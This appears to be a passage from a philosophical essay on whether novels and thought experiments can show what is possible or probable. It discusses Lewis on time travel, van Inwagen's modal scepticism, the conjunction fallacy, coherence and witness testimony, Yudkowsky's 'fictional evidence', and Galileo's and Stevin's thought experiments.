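Philosophers still disagree with parts of the argument. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, an anniversary review that borrows Lewis's title, discusses Kadri Vihvelin's objection that people can do something, in the ordinary sense, only if they would, or at least might, succeed if they tried. Tim would fail whatever he tried, so he can't kill Grandfather in that sense, and Wasserman agrees. The objection affects Lewis's account of Tim's abilities but not his conclusion that travel to the past is possible.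 Vihvelin accepts that conclusion but thinks that time travellers are less free than other people.

Relativity causes more trouble because, on its standard interpretation, there is no single objective order of all events, and so no external time for a traveller's personal time to disagree with. One reply Wasserman considers is that time travel of Lewis's kind could still happen in worlds where relativity is false, but those worlds would be quite unlike what physicists believe ours to be.

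Lewis accepted at the outset that a world with time travel would be very strange and would differ "in fundamental ways from the world we think is ours". He had metaphysical possibility in mind, and was not arguing that the actual laws of nature allow time travel, a question physicists have studied separately through work on wormholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) gives the traditional definition that a claim is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world. On the usual view, everything physically possible is also metaphysically possible, and everything metaphysically possible is also logically possible, but neither holds in reverse.

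Stokes (2006), in *Art and Modal Knowledge*, gives examples from Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne of different kinds of possibility. Something both red and not red is impossible in every sense. Something red that takes up no space breaks no rule of logic, but it could not exist. Travelling faster than light breaks only a law of nature, and travelling faster than the space shuttle breaks no law of any kind. If Lewis was right, Tim's journey is at least as possible as travelling faster than light.

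### From imaginable to possible

Besides telling a story about Tim, Lewis explained away each contradiction that people claimed to find in time travel. Someone who finishes a novel has usually only failed to notice a contradiction.

*Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) recounts Peter van Inwagen's 1998 analogy for the mistake of treating a failure to find a contradiction as proof that a claim is possible. In the analogy, a map correctly labels some islands "uninhabitable" and labels none "habitable", and the mapmaker never claimed to have labelled every uninhabitable island. An island without a label might therefore be a paradise or a bare rock. Similarly, a contradiction shows that a claim is impossible, but many impossible claims contain no contradiction that logic can detect. The summary also includes Alvin Plantinga's example of a prime number that is also a prime minister,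 which logic alone can't rule out even though no number could hold the office.

Stephen Yablo (1993) suggested that imagination can give better evidence of what is possible than a search for contradictions. On his account, people have evidence that a claim is possible if they can imagine a world that they take to make it true. They don't have to imagine every detail. Someone can imagine a tiger whose stripes have a definite arrangement without imagining which arrangement it is. This evidence can mislead, as eyesight can.

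Van Inwagen adopted this test and argued that people cannot pass it for claims remote from everyday life. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, quote his example of transparent iron. You might imagine a Nobel laureate who thanks supporters of the long search for transparent iron and then holds up something that looks like a chunk of glass. Nothing in the scene makes the chunk iron, since you would picture the same thing if the scientists were committing a fraud or playing a joke. Van Inwagen thought that to imagine transparent iron you would need the sort of structural detail that physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

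This is a serious problem for novels, because a novelist would write a scene like the Nobel ceremony. Fiction mostly describes what people see, say and feel, but the possibility of transparent iron depends on how atoms absorb light, which even a very long novel about the laureate could leave out.

Van Inwagen included time machines in his list of things we cannot properly imagine, which puts him at odds with Lewis. He would presumably say that Lewis had imagined a man who appears in 1920 with a rifle, and not a time machine. Lewis could answer that his argument didn't depend on the machine, since he was arguing that a pattern of events was not contradictory. That seems a good answer to anyone who thinks the grandfather case makes time travel impossible, but not to someone who suspects some other obstacle that neither Lewis nor his critics have thought of.

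Van Inwagen also argued that claims about remote possibilities tend to end in stalemate. Suppose one novelist writes about a narrator who goes on existing after all matter has vanished, and another writes about the same narrator in a world that contains only matter. Both books may read perfectly well. But if a material thing could never have been immaterial, or vice versa, the narrator must be one or the other. One of the novelists has then described something impossible, and we can't tell which by rereading the books.

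Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object that van Inwagen's scepticism assumes that whatever is possible is true in some possible world, and they think it far from obvious that there are any possible worlds. They still defend a weaker thesis, which they think is enough to support his warning about how philosophers use remote possibilities. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* raises the worry that his demand for detail would also undermine everyday judgements. Van Inwagen agrees that we know a table could have stood two feet to the left, but hardly anyone could describe that situation atom by atom. We probably know it because we have moved many tables, and that experience makes up for the missing detail. Nobody has comparable experience of transparent iron, or of alien species over millions of years.

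Stokes is more optimistic about fiction than van Inwagen. He values novels because they offer candidate possibilities and detailed situations in which to examine them. But he doesn't think making sense is a reliable sign that a story is possible, since works of art often depict things that could not exist. Readers have to put the parts together, add what they know about the actual world, and check for contradictions. If they find none, they have good reason to think the story possible. Stokes admits that readers seldom do this in the middle of a novel, and that doing so would spoil much of the point of reading it.

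Some invented figures show how much this examination matters. Suppose that on a first reading, 95 per cent of stories about possible events seem free of contradiction, and so do 80 per cent of stories about impossible ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a reader who began at even odds that the events are possible ends at 54 per cent. Suppose that after a close examination, 95 per cent of the possible stories still seem consistent, but only 20 per cent of the impossible ones do. The ratio rises to 4.75, and the reader ends at about 83 per cent. Van Inwagen's complaint is, in effect, that for remote subjects even a close examination exposes few of the impossible stories.

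### Impossible stories that make sense

Gilbert Plumer thinks that stories that seem possible often are not. In *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?* (2020), he uses "impossible fiction" to mean one that involves a systemic logical or metaphysical impossibility, not merely a physical one. By this definition, faster-than-light starships would not make *Permanence* an impossible fiction. The inconsistent location of Watson's war wound presumably would not make the Holmes stories impossible either, because it affects so little else.

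Plumer's examples are less obvious. In Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, the people of the planet Gethen regularly change sex. A reader might conclude that human beings could have lived that way. But Plumer suggests that the Gethenians may have traits that are incompatible with human nature, in which case the novel describes a life that is possible for some other creature but not for us. He also considers Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, in which rational people come across evidence of the supernatural. Someone who holds that rational inquiry presupposes that everything has a natural cause could call the novel impossible. No detail of the plot would settle whether they are right, because the question is about rationality.

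A story can sometimes settle whether something is possible. Lewis wrote in 1983 that he found it very hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, and added, "If there could be, a story could prove it." He thought such a story works like an example in philosophy, which he called "just a concise bit of fiction" (quoted in García-Carpintero). Plumer replies that he has probably met dignified beggars in various parts of the world, so nobody needs the story. He may be right about beggars, but Lewis's example still helps explain when a story would be enough. Readers already know what begging and dignity are, so they can tell whether a character combines them. By contrast, whether transparent iron is possible depends on facts that neither the novelist nor the reader has.

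The philosopher Graham Priest wrote a story that could not be true on any ordinary view of logic. In "Sylvan's Box" (1997), Priest, as narrator, goes through the papers of his late friend, the logician Richard Sylvan, and finds a small box labelled "Impossible Object". He opens it and sees that it is empty and also has a little carved figure fixed to the bottom. The contradiction is the point of the story, so an editor could not correct it as they might correct the inconsistency about Watson's wound.

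Readers follow "Sylvan's Box" without difficulty, working out what is going on much as they would in any other story. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, but readers do not conclude that the box also contains an elephant, or that Sylvan is alive. Priest, who believes that some contradictions are actually true, took this to show that a story can be inconsistent and still make good sense. Whether or not any contradictions are true, if people can follow a plot that contains an open one, the ease with which they follow *Permanence* is little evidence that it has no hidden ones.

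### An orderly world that is not ours

Richard Garfinkle's *Celestial Matters* raises the opposite problem, because it is very orderly but we know it isn't true. In the novel, Aristotle's heavens are real and living things arise from non-living matter, as De Smedt and De Cruz note. In Aristotle's physics, earthy matter naturally falls towards the centre of the universe, while the matter of the heavens moves in circles, so Garfinkle's Greeks build a spaceship out of a piece of the Moon. Events follow from the rules of this world, and a reader who learns them can often predict what will happen next.

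People learned by observation that they do not live in that universe. Tycho Brahe measured the position of the comet of 1577 and found that it was farther away than the Moon, moving through regions that the solid spheres were supposed to fill. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur boiled broth in flasks whose long, bent necks kept out dust, and nothing grew in it. Galileo argued that one part of Aristotle's physics, the claim that heavier bodies fall faster, contradicts itself. But the theories of solid spheres and spontaneous generation do not contradict themselves, and it took observations to refute them.

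It is less clear whether Garfinkle's universe is metaphysically possible. Many philosophers would say it is, because they think the laws of nature could have been different. Van Inwagen thinks we can't know whether they could have been. According to the encyclopedia, Sydney Shoemaker holds that metaphysical and physical possibility coincide, so on his view Garfinkle has described something impossible, however consistent it is. The same disagreement affects Lewis, since he allowed that a world with time travel might be fundamentally different from ours.

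### What a counterexample can do

Even so, a consistent story can refute a claim that something is impossible or that one thing must follow from another, because a single possible case is enough to disprove such a claim. Beltrami's circle refuted the belief that the fifth postulate follows from the other four, and Tim's missed shot refutes the belief that any story about a grandson who travels to the past to kill his grandfather must contradict itself.

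*Permanence* similarly shows that one version of Fermi's paradox depends on the premise that species which develop technology usually keep it. In that version, we must be able to see other civilisations because life is common and the galaxy is old. Both premises hold in Schroeder's galaxy, yet there is almost nobody to see. The extra premise may well be true, and Schroeder gives no evidence against it, but anyone making the argument now has to defend it, just as geometers after Beltrami had to treat the fifth postulate as a separate assumption.

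A consistent story can only answer a claim that something is impossible if it addresses the same kind of impossibility. If a biologist says that evolution could never take consciousness away from a species that has it, the consistency of Schroeder's novel doesn't refute the claim, because the claim is about the laws of nature, not the laws of logic. Cave fish that lost their eyes after generations in the dark are a better answer, because they show that evolution can remove a complicated ability that has stopped being useful. Van Inwagen accepts this kind of reasoning, from what is actual to what is possible, and it is much safer than reasoning from what is imaginable. Biologists would have to judge whether consciousness is enough like eyesight for the comparison to hold.

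## Whether coherence and detail make a story more probable

In most good novels, the claims are consistent and also support and explain one another, a property philosophers call coherence. In *Permanence*, the ruins, the deciphered records and the shortage of anyone to talk to all fit the same history of fading consciousness, which can make Schroeder's galaxy feel real. Each new detail seems to strengthen that impression but lowers the probability that the whole story is true.

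Two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone, since every situation in which both hold is one in which each holds. This is the conjunction rule. To find the probability of a longer story, multiply the probability of its first detail by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

$$P(A_1, A_2, \dots, A_{10}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_{10} \mid A_1, \dots, A_9)$$

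If a story has ten details, each 80 per cent probable given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. With twenty such details, it is about 1 per cent.

Coherence can make it more likely that all of a story's details are true. Ten unrelated details that are each 30 per cent probable have about six chances in a million of all being true. If the details instead fit together so well that each one after the first is 80 per cent probable given those before it, the chance is about 4 per cent. A coherent story can therefore be far more probable than a jumble of equally unusual details, but never more probable than its least probable detail.

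The rule applies to the story as a whole. A reader who only wants to know whether consciousness usually fades can ignore the plot of *Permanence*, and its many details then don't lower the probability of that claim. They don't raise it either, which is harder to accept because people often judge a detailed account more probable than a bare one.

### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. By the conjunction rule, the first is at least as probable, since every feminist bank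 teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose the second.

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match.

The same thing happened when the extra detail supplied a cause. Students read about a Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by probability. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed one of his employees, and 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. Another group's list added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked that version above drug addiction. The version with a motive makes a better story, but it is less probable, because he might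 have killed for another reason, such as revenge or self-defence.

Forecasts showed the same pattern. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate the probability of a flood somewhere in North America during 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2 per cent. Other students estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent. Professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul gave a 0.14 per cent chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others at the congress gave a 0.47 per cent chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland.

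Critics have questioned how much of this is bad reasoning. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence". Someone who thinks the question is which description of Linda the evidence better supports can reasonably choose the feminist bank teller. Gigerenzer also emphasised that many such errors become less common when researchers ask about numbers of people instead of probabilities, as Tversky and Kahneman had already found. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman thought the error became less common because counting helps people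 see that one group contains the other, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the main reason was that "how many" is less ambiguous than "probable".

The ambiguity of "probable" can't explain everything, because many people make the same mistake when choosing between bets, where they don't have to interpret the word. When Tversky and Kahneman offered students a choice of bets on Linda, with $10 for a win, 56 per cent still bet that she was a feminist bank teller, although the other bet, that she was a bank teller, would pay whenever that one did. They also let students bet real money on sequences of colours from a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with an extra green at the start, so it could not appear unless the shorter one did. About 65 per cent chose the longer one, presumably because it looked more like the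 output of a mostly green die.

How often people make the mistake varies a great deal. Only 36 per cent of graduate students with several statistics courses made it in a direct test. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found fewer errors than the original study when they offered small payments, and fewer still when participants could consult one another. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's research programme but much less so to his attempt to overturn the original findings, which seems fair. Readers absorbed in a novel are in the conditions that produce the most errors, because they have no reward for judging correctly and nobody asks them to count cases.

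A more charitable reading of the forecasts is that someone who sees only the word "flood" may not think of a Californian earthquake, and the longer description reminds them of one way a flood could happen. But that is a reason to raise the estimate for any flood, and the estimate for a flood caused by an earthquake must still be no higher than that.

### Witnesses who agree

Coherence nevertheless seems to be good evidence in ordinary life. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) describes three dubious witnesses to a robbery. One says that John was at the scene, another that John has a gun, and a third that John moved a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. We would trust none of them alone, but together they make a strong case against John.

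Some philosophers have thought that all justification is like this. If every belief needs a reason and every reason needs another, the chain seems to go on forever. Laurence BonJour answered in 1985 that we primarily justify whole systems of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, BonJour holds that a system is more coherent the more its beliefs support one another and the fewer unexplained anomalies it contains. On this account, a belief is justified by belonging to a system that is coherent enough.

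An earlier argument by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis, who wrote the time-travel paper) shows how agreement can count as evidence. Suppose that one of 100 people committed a robbery and nothing distinguishes them, so the odds that Steve did it are 1 to 99. A poor witness identifies the robber one time in twelve and otherwise names one of the other 99 people at random. The witness will name Steve with probability 1/12 if Steve is guilty and 1/108 if he is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the witness names Steve, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent.

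If a second, equally unreliable witness independently names Steve, the odds become 81 to 99, a probability of about 45 per cent. A third such witness would raise the probability to 88 per cent. Lewis explained that mistaken witnesses have many wrong answers to choose from, so they will rarely settle on the same one by accident.

This depends on the witnesses being independent and each having some knowledge of who did it. If the second witness copied the first, he would have named Steve whether or not Steve was guilty, so his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at about 8 per cent. If neither witness saw anything and each picked a name out of a hat, each would have named Steve one time in 100 whoever did it, so their agreement is not evidence of his guilt and the probability stays at 1 per cent.

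BonJour thought that the second condition was unnecessary, and that enough agreement among independent witnesses would make them credible even if none had any credibility to begin with. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved this wrong under the usual definitions of independence and lack of credibility in probability theory. BonJour's view is tempting because if fifty people who claimed to be picking names out of a hat all said "Steve", anyone would suspect that some of them knew something. But a person could suspect this only if they had not been certain that all fifty were guessing. Huemer later argued that the usual definitions do not capture what BonJour had in mind, and BonJour himself gradually moved away from the theory.

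### When more coherence means less probability

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, including several eyewitness reports, but a credible witness reports seeing Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The enlarged set of beliefs is more coherent, because the twin explains the alibi. But it contains one more claim, so by the conjunction rule it is less likely that all of its claims are true.

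Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted the arithmetic but thought that the probability of each belief matters, not that of the whole set. Discovering the twin does make it more probable that Dunnit is guilty.

Luc Bovens and Olsson found a different fault. Klein and Warfield compared the probabilities of the shorter and longer sets of claims without counting the reports as evidence, although the detective has those reports. In the encyclopedia's simpler case, Tweety's friends have a report from Jane that Tweety is a bird and one from Carl that Tweety can't fly. These reports fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose penguins are the only flightless birds Tweety could be, and after hearing Jane and Carl you think there is a 10 per cent chance that Tweety is one. If Rick's report has a likelihood ratio of 9, it raises the chance to 50 per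 cent. The longer account is then five times as probable as the shorter one was before Rick's report.

This reply works for detectives but not for novelists. A novelist who invents a twin to reconcile two badly fitting parts of a plot makes the plot more coherent, but has no new evidence to offset the additional claim. Klein and Warfield's conclusion therefore holds for the novel, even though it fails for the investigation.

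Even with genuine reports, coherence is an imperfect guide to probability. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann write that coherence increases our confidence in information from independent and partly reliable sources, other things being equal. But in a 2003 book they proved that no measure of coherence always gives the more probable set of reports the higher score, even when the sources are equally reliable.

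An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Take two sets of three statements, each set with a 10 per cent chance of being entirely true. In set A, there is also a 10 per cent chance that exactly one statement is false and an 80 per cent chance that all three are false. In set B, there is a 90 per cent chance that exactly two are false. For each set, three independent witnesses each report a different statement. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the chance of being entirely true rises to 40 per cent for set A and 31 per cent for set B. If the ratio is 20, it rises to 95 per cent for set A and 98 per cent for set B.

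The order changes because good witnesses are almost never wrong about two or three statements at once, so the main danger is a single error, which is possible only in set A. Weak witnesses are often wrong, which favors set A, because its most likely failure requires all three to be wrong together. A measure of coherence depends only on the statements, so it has to rank A and B the same way whoever reports them, and either ranking will be wrong for some witnesses.

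Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 using just two witnesses who say the same thing. Any measure whose score for their agreement depends on how probable the statement was beforehand will go wrong at some level of reliability. Coherence can still be useful despite both theorems. *Coherence as a heuristic* (Angere 2008) treats it as a rule of thumb and reports computer simulations in which, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is more probable in most cases.

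### One author and many statements

The theorems assume the conditions most favorable to coherence, namely independent witnesses who have some credibility. A novel meets neither condition, since all its statements come from one person who was free to make them up. Olsson points out that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. C. I. Lewis had earlier written that if someone invented a set of statements "the way a novelist writes a novel", their agreement "would be no evidence of fact".

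The clues in *Permanence* look independent to the explorers, because geology should have nothing to do with what the ancient records mean. Three real, independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise a claim's probability from 1 per cent to 88 per cent. Outside the novel, all three were invented by one author who has had no contact with alien species, so they leave the claim at 1 per cent. A second novelist's agreement would not help either, since no novelist has had such contact and writers in the genre often borrow from one another.

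Many incompatible stories can also be equally coherent, which is the basis of the alternative-systems objection to BonJour's theory. If coherence were enough to justify belief, a reader of *Permanence* could justifiably believe that intelligent species usually lose their consciousness, and a reader of an equally well-made novel could justifiably believe that they nearly always keep it. Suppose a library contains twenty equally coherent accounts of the galaxy, no two of which can both be true. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so on average each has at most a 5 per cent chance. A reader judging by coherence alone has no reason to put any of them above that average.

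Philosophers who rely on coherence usually answer by giving observation a special role. BonJour required a system of beliefs to include a reasonable variety that arise spontaneously, such as those from sight, and to treat many of them as reliable. Paul Thagard's theory gives observation reports some acceptability of their own, and treats different explanations of the same fact as conflicting unless they are connected. On such theories, our failure to detect alien civilizations can support Schroeder's idea, but the invented ruins on Dis cannot.

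### The loveliest explanation

A story can be attractive for reasons that have little to do with its probability. The philosopher Peter Lipton (1991) distinguished the likeliest explanation, the one best supported by the evidence, from the loveliest, the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. A conspiracy theory can be lovely, since it traces many apparently unrelated events to a single cause, and still be very unlikely. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely to be true, but it isn't lovely, because it explains almost nothing.

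Tversky and Kahneman had similarly suggested that a good hypothesis, like a good forecast, has to balance how informative it is against how probable it is. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than one that it will be between 3 and 12, although the wider forecast is more likely to be right. "Feminist bank teller" is more informative about Linda than "bank teller", which may be part of its appeal.

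Lipton argued that scientists often use the loveliness of an explanation as a guide to how likely it is, though he had to answer the objection that there is no obvious reason why the actual world should be the loveliest possible one. In science, this use of loveliness is somewhat constrained, because a theory has to account for facts that its inventor did not choose. Schroeder's account of the galaxy is lovely because it connects the silence of the sky to the evolution of minds, but only the silence is a fact he had to explain.

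### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, calls the mistake of treating a story as if it had happened "generalization from fictional evidence". According to LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, he coined the phrase in a 2003 talk before writing *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky had found that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people answered with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe that the films were prophecies, but someone who asked "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" seemed to be reasoning as if it had done so on another planet and might do so here.

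Besides the familiar point that writers prefer exciting events, Yudkowsky argues that stories do not use probability distributions, so even a careful writer cannot use a story to set out an analysis. He illustrates this with a mock scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A forecaster can say "I don't know" and spread the probability over several outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one. In his earlier essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky invited readers to count the details that their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

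Yudkowsky also thought that starting from a story makes people skip most of the work of gathering evidence. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose that a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) equally likely possibilities. After 98 bits of evidence, its odds are still only about 1 to 4, and ten more bits bring them to 256 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth discussing, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has none of those 98 bits.

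This argument is persuasive against whole scenarios, with details such as human batteries and black leather coats. It is weaker against a simple claim that a reader takes from a story, which rules out much less. It takes far fewer bits to single out "Most intelligent species eventually lose their consciousness" than to single out the plot of *Permanence*. But somebody still has to single out the claim, and a novelist may do so for reasons unrelated to its truth.

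Wei Dai replied in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) that fiction can provide insight even if it can't provide much evidence. For Dai, one main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had not thought of but should have given some prior probability. A perfect reasoner would already have considered every hypothesis, so only limited minds need insight. Dai's example was Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which greatly influenced Dai's life.

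Dai's distinction explains how a reader can properly change their probabilities after reading a story that contains no evidence. Suppose someone had divided 100 per cent among three explanations of the silent sky and had never thought of Schroeder's. After reading *Permanence*, they might give it 1 per cent and reduce the others slightly. This corrects an omission, and the figure should not depend on the novel's coherence or on whether the idea came from a novel, a friend, an article or a dream.

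One commenter on Dai's essay claimed more broadly that an idea is somewhat more likely to be true if it has occurred to somebody, since people generally think a little before they propose something. That is probably true when the proposer knows the subject, but the effect must be small for subjects nobody knows much about. Another commenter thought it sad to have to rely on fiction for insight, because trying directly to work out what could happen should work better than looking for an entertaining plot. Dai acknowledged that some ideas in fiction may be unhelpful distractions, and asked whether people can learn to tell them from insights.

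*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) argues that a story can also give readers evidence about themselves, because their reactions to invented events are real. Someone moved by a scene in which a time traveller shows Vincent van Gogh his future fame may discover something about their own need for recognition. A commenter on the essay warns that it is easy to take this too far. If a novelist writes that a certain policy made everyone happy, a reader may rightly learn that they value that kind of happiness but wrongly come to favour the policy, because the novelist invented the link between the two.

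Yudkowsky did accept that an author's choices can be some evidence. In a discussion of whether connecting computers to brains would make people much more intelligent, someone pointed out that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending a person who had never existed. He decided it made more sense to say that Vinge had chosen to portray Tunç that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best forecast.

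Vinge was a computer scientist, so his forecast would have been some evidence. Suppose he would have written a modestly enhanced traveller with probability 0.6 if such devices will in fact bring modest gains, and with probability 0.4 if they will bring enormous ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would move a reader from even odds to 60 per cent. If he needed a weakened character for the plot, he might have written Tunç that way with probability 0.7 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, which would move the same reader to only about 52 per cent. This evidence counts once, however many scenes Tunç appears in, because every scene reflects the same author's opinion.

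## Stories as thought experiments

Vinge's portrait of Tunç could be evidence only because Vinge knew more about computers than most of his readers. A thought experiment doesn't seem to need an expert. One person describes an imaginary case, and others who work through it learn something about the world that nobody has observed or vouched for. If novels can work the same way, readers might learn from *Permanence* even though Schroeder knew nothing about aliens.

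### Galileo's falling bodies

The followers of Aristotle believed that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), Galileo replied by imagining a musket ball tied to a cannon ball and dropped with it. The musket ball is slower, so it should hold the cannon ball back, and the pair should fall more slowly than the cannon ball alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. This contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed, because tying two together then doesn't change their speed.

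Galileo seems to have found out how real objects fall without needing to drop any. But his refutation of the old rule is much stronger than his case for the new one. Suppose that iron falls slightly faster than wood, whatever the size of the pieces. A falling body's acceleration is the pull of gravity on it divided by its inertia, meaning its resistance to being moved. Choose units so that a large iron ball has a pull of 10 and an inertia of 10, which gives an acceleration of 1, and suppose that a small wooden ball has a pull of 0.9 and an inertia of 1, which gives 0.9. Tied together, they accelerate at

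$$\frac{10 + 0.9}{10 + 1} \approx 0.99$$

This lies between the two separate values, so there is no contradiction. A world in which different materials fall at different rates is consistent, and physicists had to measure whether ours is like that. The French satellite MICROSCOPE compared falling cylinders of titanium and platinum in orbit, and its final results, published in 2022, showed no difference to within a few parts in a thousand trillion.

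### Where the knowledge comes from

The philosopher John Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument, sometimes a disguised one. Its premises come from experience and its conclusion follows by ordinary reasoning. Its picturesque details may help people follow the argument but are not needed. On this view, a thought experiment is exactly as good as its premises and reasoning. Norton compares believing that it can do more to believing in an oracle that claims mysterious powers but predicts only what people could have worked out from ordinary experience.

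James Robert Brown thinks that in a few thought experiments, including Galileo's, people go beyond what experience has taught them. They grasp a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers believe mathematicians grasp truths about numbers. He accepts that such insight can be wrong. Critics complain that he offers no way to tell good thought experiments from bad ones. The encyclopedia entry, which Brown co-wrote, replies that nobody else has a theory of when intuitions are reliable either, and suggests that drunk or inattentive people would probably have unreliable intuitions.

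The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there was no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. Sober and attentive readers could find this argument as convincing as Galileo's, but it is mistaken, because space could be finite and still have no edge, just as a circle has a finite length and no end.

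Other philosophers place thought experiments between Norton's arguments and Brown's insights. Tamar Gendler pointed out that Galileo's opponents could have escaped the contradiction by saying that the balls fall as two bodies when loosely tied and as one body when firmly tied. This answer is consistent, but hardly anyone who pictures the balls can believe that the tightness of a knot affects how they fall. On Gendler's account, picturing the case leads people to reorganise their ideas about falling bodies around a conviction they already had but had never put into words.

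Nancy Nersessian has a related view, in which people use the story as instructions for building a mental model of the situation, then run the model to see what happens. According to the encyclopedia, the biggest problem for this account is explaining how a model, which does not consist of statements, can give someone a reason to change a belief.

A thought experiment by Simon Stevin, a contemporary of Galileo, shows how useful unnoticed knowledge can be. He imagined a chain draped over a triangular block with two frictionless slopes, one longer than the other. Most people can't tell whether the chain would slide. Stevin then imagined joining its ends with extra links that hang below the block, making a loop. If the loop began to slide, each link would take the place of the next, leaving the arrangement unchanged, so the loop would have to slide for ever. Everyone knows this doesn't happen.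 Since the extra links hang evenly and pull equally on both sides, the original chain must balance without them. The physicist Ernst Mach thought that people rely here on "instinctive knowledge" picked up from past experience.

David Lewis described a similar use for stories in his postscripts to "Truth in Fiction". He thought most people have plenty of evidence whose significance they have missed because they never asked the right question. When a claim is obviously true in a story, readers may wonder whether it is also true of the actual world, and sometimes asking is enough for them to see that they already have good evidence for it. For example, someone who reads about a man who is generous only when others are watching may realise that they have known several people like that.

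Lewis's proposal explains how a reader can learn from an author who knows no more than the reader does. It applies only when the reader already has the evidence, and readers of *Permanence* have almost no evidence about the fate of other species.

### The case for stories

The philosopher Noël Carroll, whom Plumer discusses, thinks of Graham Greene's *The Third Man* as a counterexample to the rule that loyalty to a friend should always come before loyalty to a cause. In the story, a man learns that his old friend Harry Lime has been selling diluted penicillin in post-war Vienna, and eventually helps the police to trap him. Readers who think he was right to do so can't also accept the rule. A rule about what people should always do applies to imaginary cases as well as real ones, so it doesn't matter that Lime never existed. But the story isn't evidence of how often people betray their friends.

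Currie and colleagues note that the story's message is something of a platitude, since almost everyone agrees that we shouldn't help our friends do evil. They also cite Carroll's view that art mostly teaches people how to apply principles they already hold. A vivid reminder can be valuable when someone is tempted to ignore what they know.

Catherine Elgin emphasises exemplification, in which something serves as a sample of a property it has. Briesen (2021), in *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, uses her example of an air sample from a mine, which shows how much carbon monoxide the air contains. A sample need not resemble the whole in other ways, so Elgin thinks even a strictly false idealisation can give insight. On her view, works of art can likewise draw attention to overlooked features of the world. For instance, she thinks *King Lear* alerts us to the danger of mistaking extravagant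 declarations of love for real love.

Briesen agrees that works of art can suggest hypotheses worth testing, but doesn't think this is special to art. A real marathon runner staggering towards collapse exemplifies the body's dependence on a steady supply of nutrients. The comparison with mine air also has a weakness, since we trust the sample because somebody took it from the mine, whereas Shakespeare made up Lear's daughters. The play can make us wonder whether flatterers behave like that, but to know that they do, we need to have met some or read about real ones.

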